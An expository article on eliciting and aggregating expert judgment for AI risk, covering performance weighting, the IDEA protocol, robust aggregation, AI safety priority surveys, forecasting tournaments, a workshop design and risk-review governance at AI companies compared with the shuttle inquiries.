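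In the example, much depends on a single question. If one of the test answers had fallen below the tester's range instead of inside it, the tester's calibration score would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.10 and the tester's weight from 67% to 39%. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one question can change an expert's score by a factor of three or more in real studies too.

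### Does weighting help on new questions?

In early comparisons, Cooke and Goossens found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results with the model's own scoring formula and on the same questions that had set the weights. Reusing those questions would tend to favour performance weights.

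Robert Clemen proposed a fairer test, which sets the weights using all but one question and then checks the prediction for that question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in one analysis but not in a larger one.

Colson and Cooke argue that this test is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question always gives more weight to whoever did badly on it. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

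They instead set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies (P = 0.001). *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42. Performance weighting was somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting on new questions (0.43 against 0.54), but its ranges were much narrower.

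Those combined scores still come from the model's own formula, so the size of the errors is easier to interpret. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of their performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions. Equal weighting therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions.

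One question in those studies asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their best guesses averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A panel can get this benefit from combining distributions without deciding who is the better expert.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether skill lasts from one question to the next. When they randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members, the differences between members were much smaller than in the real panels. So specialists answering questions from their field seem to differ in lasting skill, unlike the people who guessed calories and pennies in the star-network experiment. Cooke helped write both of the large favourable evaluations, but the data are public.

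### Weights that create a dominant voice

Performance weighting can give one person more influence than any talkative member would have. Organisers usually pick the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions, and this often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every test question had calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98.2% of the weight. Being the best of a poorly calibrated group is a weak reason to let one person largely determine the result.

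Poor scores are normal. In 45 published studies, 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts, which did better without a cut-off. With the best-scoring cut-off, the panels had an effective number of only 1.2 to 1.4 experts, and their errors on new questions ranged from 6% smaller than with equal weights to 1% larger. Without a cut-off, the effective number was about 3 to 4, and errors were 16 to 19% smaller. These are simulations of one kind of question, but they suggest that a panel should use moderate performance weights, for instance by capping each expert's weight at a third.

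Related test questions cause another problem, because the calibration score assumes that all the questions are independent. If all ten ask about attacks on the same filter, one undiscovered weakness could make a careful expert miss all ten. In the political violence study, 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that assigning weights adds uncertainty that equal weighting avoids.

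### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps group discussion but has members make private estimates before and after it. Each member first studies the question and privately gives their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50 and 100% that the truth lies in that range. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ, what the question means and what evidence exists. Members then give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so members don't have to agree.

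This is the estimate-talk-estimate procedure with ranges added. It would let the tester explain the flaw and let a junior member disagree privately with the senior one in the final estimate.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight remote groups and scored their estimates once the events had happened. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. People's backgrounds did not predict how well they did. Burgman and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops.

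Structured discussion helped these groups, but neither test compared the protocol with an ordinary meeting, so it is unclear how much the structure itself contributed. A persuasive member could still sway the discussion.

The protocol can produce rankings as well as numbers. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again, without seeking consensus.

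Organisers often finish by averaging the experts' low values and high values separately. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, this gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither believes. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence on this shortcut as mixed but accepts it for its simplicity. When experts disagree sharply, combining their distributions is safer because it keeps the disagreement visible.

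### One extreme or strategic member

A panel that doesn't test its members can still limit each member's influence through the rule it uses to combine their estimates. The usual choices are the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. The panel's honest estimates are 10, 20, 20, 25, 35, 45 and 55.

| What the members report | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
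|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| The member at 55 reports 100 | 36.4 | 29 | 25 |
| The member at 35 reports 100 | 39.3 | 33 | 25 |
| The senior member, at 20, reports 0 | 27.1 | 27 | 25 |
| The members at 45 and 55 both report 100 | 44.3 | 40 | 25 |

Exaggeration always moves the mean. It leaves the trimmed mean unchanged only when the exaggerator was already the most extreme member, and even then two people acting together can move it. The median doesn't move in any of these cases, because a member can shift it only by reporting a figure on the opposite side of it from their honest figure. If the member at 45 secretly wants the model released and reports 0, the median falls to 20.

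The median can shut out a well-informed outlier, and it is also less accurate than the mean when errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve. With seven estimates, its typical error is then about a fifth larger. But experts' errors often don't follow a bell curve. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found in 40 panels that a few enormous errors dominated the average, and that averaging best guesses was barely better than picking one expert at random. The median is therefore usually safer for quantities such as the cost of an incident, while the mean is reasonable for a percentage if nobody on the panel has a stake in the result.

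### Test questions for AI safety

Good test questions resemble the real ones and have answers that arrive soon. For an AI company's panel, these might include:

| Test question | Source of the answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of attacks got past an earlier model's safeguards? | Unpublished internal tests | Some members may already know |
| What will a new model score on a hacking test? | The test, run after the panel answers | A test score is only loosely related to real harm |
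| How many hours will outside testers need to break a new filter? | The testers' logs | Each model supplies only a few cases |
| How many AI-related fraud cases will one agency report next quarter? | The agency's figures | Reporting habits change |

Someone who does well on such questions has earned extra say on attack rates, but not necessarily on the chance of a catastrophe. A test full of biology questions will give biologists more weight, so people from several fields should write the questions. Only one of the 124 people in Burgman's workshops refused to share their estimates, so experts may be more willing to take part than organisers fear.

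AI risk studies have so far relied more on credentials and training than on measured accuracy. Saeri and colleagues required experts to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions, the kind of qualification that predicted accuracy poorly in Burgman's workshops. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models help attackers. It gives the experts simple calibration exercises to teach them to reason about probabilities, and brings in people with strong forecasting records to question their reasons.

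*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a way to check its experts without knowing the right answers. It measures whether people whose estimates are further from the group's consensus also give wider ranges. This can reveal careless answers, and the study found some, including a figure three times lower than the baseline the expert was supposed to start from. But someone who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would score badly, and if a dominant voice had shaped the consensus, people would score better by following it.

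*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge and notes that few experts know both a risk area and AI development well. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as risk-estimating panels, lists performance weighting among the standard methods in other high-stakes fields. A panel on AI safety priorities could start by adding ten test questions to its next exercise and publishing the weighted and unweighted results side by side. If the two are close, the panel doesn't need to settle who deserves more say.

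## Workshops and expert panels that rank AI safety priorities

Researchers have drawn up lists of AI safety priorities in different ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference. In *Expert Survey*, a project of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score research areas without consulting one another. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study.

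| | Singapore Consensus | O'Brien and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the options | A draft by eight researchers | The organisers' list of 105 research areas | 24 risks from an existing classification |
| Participants | More than 100 people from 11 countries | 53 of the 515 people invited | 272 people, of whom 214 finished |
| Contact between them | Comments on the draft, in writing and in person | None | Unnamed ratings and reasons over three rounds |
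| Result | A text that does not rank its topics | A ranking by average score | Average ratings, plus each person's top three concerns |

Only one of these projects involved a meeting, but a dominant voice could have influenced any of them, because someone chose the participants and the options before the judging began and someone wrote up the result afterwards.

### The invitation list

Whoever chooses a panel's participants can determine much of its result, even without voicing a view on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't. The camps also disagreed about how important AI safety is.

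Suppose a panel of seven estimates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Four sceptical members say 0.1% and three worried members say 25%, close to the figures that two real groups gave in 2023. The panel's median is 0.1%. If the organiser had replaced one sceptic with another worried member, the median would have been 25%, while the mean would have risen only from 10.8% to 14.3%. The median limits the influence of a member who exaggerates, but when opinion is split into two camps, it can magnify the effect of the organiser's choice of members.

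O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers used as examples of each research area. These people know their areas well but stand to gain if funders decide to fund them. The team asked everybody to score only the areas they knew. Because the answers were anonymous, the team could not check whether people favoured their own work.

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists through a database of experts, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. They tracked invitations for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited took part. The other 109 panellists, or 40%, must have come through the form or the networks. The team warns that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Among the panellists who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at companies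 building the most advanced AI. Company staff have an interest in the outcome, but they may also know about unpublished test results.

Inviting newcomers gives more influence to whoever speaks to them first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The study had no comparison group, and the newcomers may have learned something true. But if a workshop for funders opens with a talk by one side, the speaker could influence the result more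 than any participant in the discussion.

### The list of options

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of 105 areas largely from a 2024 review of safety problems, then revised it after consulting about 15 experts. Respondents suggested 16 more research directions in their comments, too late for others to score them. The team left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. An area can therefore be missing from the top of the ranking because experts thought it unpromising, too few of them rated it, or the survey didn't include it.

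A rating scale can also exclude an option. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was harm to AI systems, if they turn out to be capable of suffering. The severity scale covered harm to people, property, the environment and institutions, so panellists struggled to rate it. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

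The way the classification divides up risks can also affect which one comes first. Each panellist chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while 22.1% chose large-scale disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. The last two are closely related, and if the classification had combined them, the combined risk would have come first as long as fewer than about 17% of panellists had chosen both. Weapons and cyberattacks is also a broad category, covering both governments' autonomous weapons and lone hackers, and it might not have come first if it had been split.

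### Ratings without discussion

Respondents to the IAPS survey could not talk over or defer to one another. One person could still have a large effect on the result, because the 105 areas received only 546 assessments, or about five each.

The experts rated the importance and tractability of research areas from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Three experts rated its importance, all giving it 5, and four rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25.

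If one of those three raters had given it a 4 for importance, it would have dropped to third place, and with a 3 it would have dropped to sixth. Each rater determined one third of its importance score, compared with one seventh for each member of an equally weighted panel of seven. The area that actually came sixth, detecting abilities that tests have missed, had 16 raters, so its high score is better evidence of what experts think.

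The published list of the 15 most promising areas doesn't match the stated rule, which required an average of at least 4 on both measures. Two of the 15 had tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.5. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. The survey is more useful for broad patterns than for exact rankings. For example, six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities.

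### Three rounds of unnamed answers

Saeri and colleagues collected ratings in September, October and November 2025. People rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. From the second round on, raters could see histograms of the group's ratings and the anonymous reasons people had given. An AI-written summary appeared above the reasons.

Writing reasons was optional at first, so panellists who liked writing could influence the others more than those who only gave ratings. One published example of the feedback lists 12 comments on the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own, a subject on which 125 panellists had claimed expertise, though there may have been more comments elsewhere. The order of the summary could also sway opinion, since the example begins with the worried experts and ends with those who find the risk implausible.

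In later rounds, the questionnaire also filled in people's earlier answers. This saved them time, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. A rating that stayed the same could therefore reflect either conviction or a lack of time to reconsider.

The paper does not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback changed people's minds. The team has published its data, so others may be able to work this out.

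Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method reduces conformity and the effects of status, citing earlier guidance. They assume that anonymity has this benefit and do not test it.

The consensus test applied to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to equal it. A supplementary file gives the second figure as 50%, and some captions mention only the 90% rule, so it is unclear which items passed which test. By the published count, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. A 50% threshold is easy to meet at the top of the scale, because a median of 5 means that more than half the raters chose 5. But the 90% rule is stricter there, since only ratings of 4 and 5 count, while 2, 3 and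 4 all count when the median is 3, so the agreement about extreme cases is probably real.

The experts agreed much less about what to worry about first. The most frequently chosen risk was among the top three concerns of 26.8% of them, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

### How much weight the Delphi figures can bear

The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Three tied at 3.49, and concentration of power came fourth at 3.47. Any one of the roughly 80 people who rated it could have closed that gap by raising their rating by 1.6 points. With scores this close, it makes sense to report the five as a group.

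The most widely quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. Catastrophe here includes financial losses above 100 billion dollars. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of them counted only events that kill at least 800 million people. The team describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard by which estimates of 20% and 3% would agree.

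Vasco Grilo raised a more basic problem in a comment on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered the same harms from all causes. If they would change little, experts may be blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway. Suppose the chance of a 100-billion-dollar cyberattack is 20% with AI and would be 15% without it. AI adds only 5 percentage points, but an expert could reasonably answer 20%. Including the risk that exists without AI could change the ranking as well as the figures, because cyberattacks would happen without AI, but harms from AI systems pursuing their own goals would not. A future panel could ask for the probability of each harm both with and without AI.

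*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues against using single probabilities for AI risk. It compares the problem to a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A single number, including an average across experts, hides how much of that range comes from ignorance. A panel could instead ask each member for the probability they can defend from evidence and the highest one they can't rule out. If a dominant voice persuaded colleagues to raise the upper figure without offering evidence that should change the lower one, that influence would then be easier to spot.

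### Drafting and approval

In Singapore, people could influence the result most directly through the draft, which an expert planning committee of eight academics wrote before the conference. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and at least 13 other sources, including research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the eight, had also chaired the International AI Safety Report. The committee sent the draft to all attendees, and the text went through several rounds of revision in response to written and spoken comments. The conference took place on 26 April 2025, and the final version is dated 8 May. Five writing coordinators worked on it, including one committee member and two staff of a Singapore government agency.

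The Singapore Consensus aims to bring together points of broad agreement, but its section on process does not mention a vote, a threshold or a procedure for settling objections. Readers therefore can't tell whether a topic was included because most people wanted it or because nobody objected strongly enough to remove it. They also can't see which proposed topics were rejected. The document covers technical research but not policy, and that choice matters more than most changes to the wording.

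None of this shows that anybody distorted the result. The drafters are leading researchers, they worked from many published sources, and more than 100 people could object. Leaving the topics unranked also lowered the stakes, since adding one did not push another down. But a participant who wanted a topic removed had to persuade the people editing the text, while the drafters only had to leave it in. The organisers could make the drafters' influence easier to check by publishing the first draft, the comments and the response to each one.

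The other two projects also had a final stage that participants did not control. O'Brien and colleagues chose the formula and the minimum number of ratings. Saeri's core team decided to highlight the 10% line, and warned that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. Many of the panellists co-authored the paper, so they at least had a reason to object to a misleading account.

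### Whether opinions converge when nobody dominates

Removing dominant voices should help people agree if those voices are the main obstacle to a sound consensus. Some projects look for disagreement instead. A policy Delphi on European AI governance, for example, used a panel of 29 experts. Few of them came from industry, though, and this method can find disagreement only among the people invited.

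In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and biological weapons, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated online, first with people of their own type and later in mixed groups. Finally, they saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. The organisers paid people for persuading others.

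The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

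The tournament may not have given people a good chance to persuade each other. In comments on the announcement, participants described waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, and one had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the results, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

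*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive follow-up in 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating in writing and meeting by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

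| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's estimate had been 250 times as high as the sceptics' and was still about 170 times as high afterwards. Some of this small convergence came from outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to give more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the argument, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

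In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars in other fields who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

These projects show that people can exchange arguments for months, with no boss in the room, and still disagree enormously. They don't prove that dominance was absent, since nobody measured influence weights. If a workshop starts out divided on the probability of catastrophe and is unanimous by the end of the day, the organisers should ask why. People probably gave way or settled on wording that each side could read differently, though somebody may have supplied a decisive fact.

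Accuracy on short-term questions has not settled the argument either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI. Experts gave it an 8.6% chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. People's accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so weighting forecasters by performance would not have favoured either camp. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

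People may agree on priorities even when they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected tests for dangerous AI abilities to be informative, and respondents to the IAPS survey also rated such tests highly. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A workshop can therefore ask people directly which work they would fund, without first getting them to agree on the size of the risk.

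### A one-day workshop

This plan is for 14 people, in two groups of seven, choosing which AI safety work a funder should support. "Direct evidence" here means experiments that tested a step in the plan and measured what groups produced. None of those experiments involved AI safety panels.

| Time | Step | Reason | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Two organisers who disagree about AI risk each invite half the participants. They write the question together and send everyone the same background papers. | Neither can settle the result through the invitations or the wording. | None |
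| 9:00 | Everyone writes down proposals in silence, along with any relevant facts that others may not know. | People produce more ideas when they don't have to wait to speak, and unshared facts come out. | Good for the number of ideas, some for sharing facts |
| 9:30 | Each group reads out its ideas in turn. Both lists go on one wall, and duplicates merge only if their authors agree. | Quiet members get their ideas on the list, and nobody can change the winner by merging rivals. | None for the merging rule |
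| 10:45 | A private ballot cuts the list to ten. | Ten items leave time for careful estimates. | None |
| 11:15 | For each item, everyone privately estimates how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how much the work would reduce it. They then say how much each kind of harm should count. | The organisers get independent judgments and can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. | Some for estimating alone first, none for separating facts from values |
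| 12:15 | During lunch, an outsider prepares a summary without names. | People can consider an argument without knowing its author's rank. | Weak |
| 13:15 | Each group reads the reasons, then the numbers, and discusses the six items with the widest disagreement. The facilitator draws the speaking order at random. | Reasons give people a basis for changing their minds, and no one always speaks first. | Some for sharing reasons, none for random order |
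| 14:45 | Everyone makes a second private estimate. | People can change their minds, or refuse to, without an audience. | Some, though its advantage over a good meeting is uncertain |
| 15:15 | The organisers compare the two groups' rankings, and everyone discusses the differences. | A talkative person in one group can't have swayed the other. | None |
| 16:00 | Two participants from opposing camps write the summary, including any dissent. Everyone votes privately on each paragraph. | One drafter can't decide what the group agreed. | None |

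The timetable has no opening speech, because participants should make their first estimates before anybody tries to persuade them. They have about an hour for 30 estimates and the questions about values, which is tight. If the organisers need to save time, they should cut the list to eight items and keep both rounds of private estimates, because without the first round nobody can see what the discussion changed.

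Organisers should assign people to the two groups at random, but make sure each includes members of both camps. If the groups still produce different rankings, the report should give both. If they agree, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because both groups read the same papers and worked from the same ten items.

Before publishing, the organisers can recalculate the ranking 14 times, leaving out a different participant each time. If an item stays in the top three every time, its place there does not depend on any one person. If an item drops out when one participant is missing, the organisers should say so, without naming the participant, and look at the reasons that person gave. This check requires only a spreadsheet, and it would have shown readers how much first place in the IAPS survey depended on three people.

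Funders who run many workshops could also test the steps that have no direct evidence. For example, they could split each workshop into two groups, draw the speaking order at random in one and let people speak freely in the other, then compare how far each group moved towards its most senior member's first estimates. Any two groups differ, so they would need to look for a pattern across 20 or 30 workshops rather than rely on one.

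## Risk reviews inside AI companies

Workshop organisers can publish two conflicting rankings and let funders choose between them, but a company that has trained a new model has to release it, restrict it or hold it back. The executives who make that decision usually also set the launch date, the safety team's budget and the pay of the people who advise them.

### Who writes, who advises and who decides

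OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The latest published version dates from April 2025, and the company still used the framework to rate Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July.

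| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards | Internal specialists, whose draft colleagues then criticise | Staff, in a "safety case" arguing that the risks are acceptably small |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person they choose, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum |
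| What outsiders see | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted | Risk reports, sometimes redacted, and outside reviews of them | Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate" |

At OpenAI, top management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve for a year, and management can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a chair in the minority could still determine the recommendation. Management can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors sits above both and can reverse a decision.

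It is less clear who prepares the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, August 2026).

In February 2025, Google DeepMind began using safety cases for dangerous capabilities and announced that general release would follow only if the appropriate governance body approved the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). A council of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, works alongside the forum. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

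None of these steps has reviewers write down their own judgments before they read or discuss the assessment. OpenAI's framework requires a record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but not of any dissent, so the chief executive could receive a four-to-three split as a single recommendation. Anthropic invites disagreement more directly by having colleagues criticise the draft, but they have already read the specialists' conclusion, so their judgments aren't independent.

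Staff outside the review have some ways to object. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. An engineer who knows about a flaw could therefore notice that the summary omits it. But by then the group has reached its view, and one employee would have to persuade it to reopen the question.

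### Rules written before the launch date

A company can limit a senior person's influence by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular test results. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold after determining in August that Astra might have reached the threshold for hacking.

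People can still disagree about how to apply the rule. Test scores help determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the advisory group also makes a "holistic" judgment of all the evidence. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly discloses the change and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Someone has to judge whether each condition is met while a competitor is already selling its product. The executives who decide on releases also have the final say on changes to the framework, subject to the board.

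According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version is organised around risk reports. A report can weigh evidence that no one anticipated when writing the rules, but its quality depends more than a fixed rule does on whether the people who write and criticise it can speak freely.

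OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing the company's most advanced training runs, and described full safety cases as a long-term aim. A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe step by step, so a critic can challenge one step without opposing the whole launch. It can also become a formality. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

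### Authority to decide and distorted advice

An executive may overrule a panel and tell it which question to answer, when the answer is due, and how much risk the company will accept. But the share of attacks that will get past the safeguards is a question of fact, and the executive's estimate of it deserves no extra weight because of their rank.

Suppose the panel's senior member is the executive who will decide on the release. The executive expects 20% of attacks to succeed, while the other six members' estimates average 31.7%. The company has promised not to release the model if it expects more than 30% of attacks to succeed.

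| | The six report honestly | The six move halfway towards the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Average of their estimates | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Position against the 30% limit | Above | Below |
| What the board sees if the executive releases the model | A decision against the panel's advice | A decision that everyone supported |

When an executive openly overrules six specialists in a risk review, the board can ask for an explanation, and the executive has a reason to think again. If the specialists instead go along with the executive's stated view, the executive makes the same choice but sincerely believes that all six looked at the evidence and agreed.

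OpenAI's framework makes it harder to separate advice from decisions, because the advisory group is supposed to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible if two safeguards work equally well and one causes less delay, but it also means the advisers have to think about the launch before they have finished judging the danger. They could avoid this by recording their risk estimate before discussing how disruptive each remedy would be.

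Pressure usually favours release, because the losses from delay are certain and immediate, while the harm from release may never happen. But if a chief executive has told the public that a model is exceptionally dangerous, staff may hesitate to report that it is weaker than expected.

### What the shuttle inquiries documented

Few companies publish what their engineers said before a bad decision, but the inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles did. Both found that engineers' doubts had either not reached the people in charge or not changed their minds.

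Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed a conference call from the night before the launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

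Thiokol's team left the call to talk among themselves. A senior executive asked the vice president for engineering to "take off his engineering hat", and four managers then decided to recommend the launch, with no vote for the engineers. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, "contrary to the views of its engineers in order to accommodate a major customer".

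The officials who gave final approval for the launch never learned that the engineers still objected, or that Thiokol had first advised against it. Managers further down had already removed the objection from the advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, and that managers had ended the effort to get them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

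The board also found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. Without pictures, they had little chance. NASA had also promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. At OpenAI, by comparison, the executives responsible for the schedule also choose the members of the advisory group.

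This comparison calls for caution because inquiries study disasters, and nobody has a matching list of launches that went well after managers overruled their engineers. Witnesses with reputations to protect also gave their accounts after the outcome was known. Engineers could study seal damage from earlier shuttle flights, but the greatest dangers of a new AI model may have no precedent. A company can also withdraw a model after release if users reach it over the internet, but not if it has published the weights.

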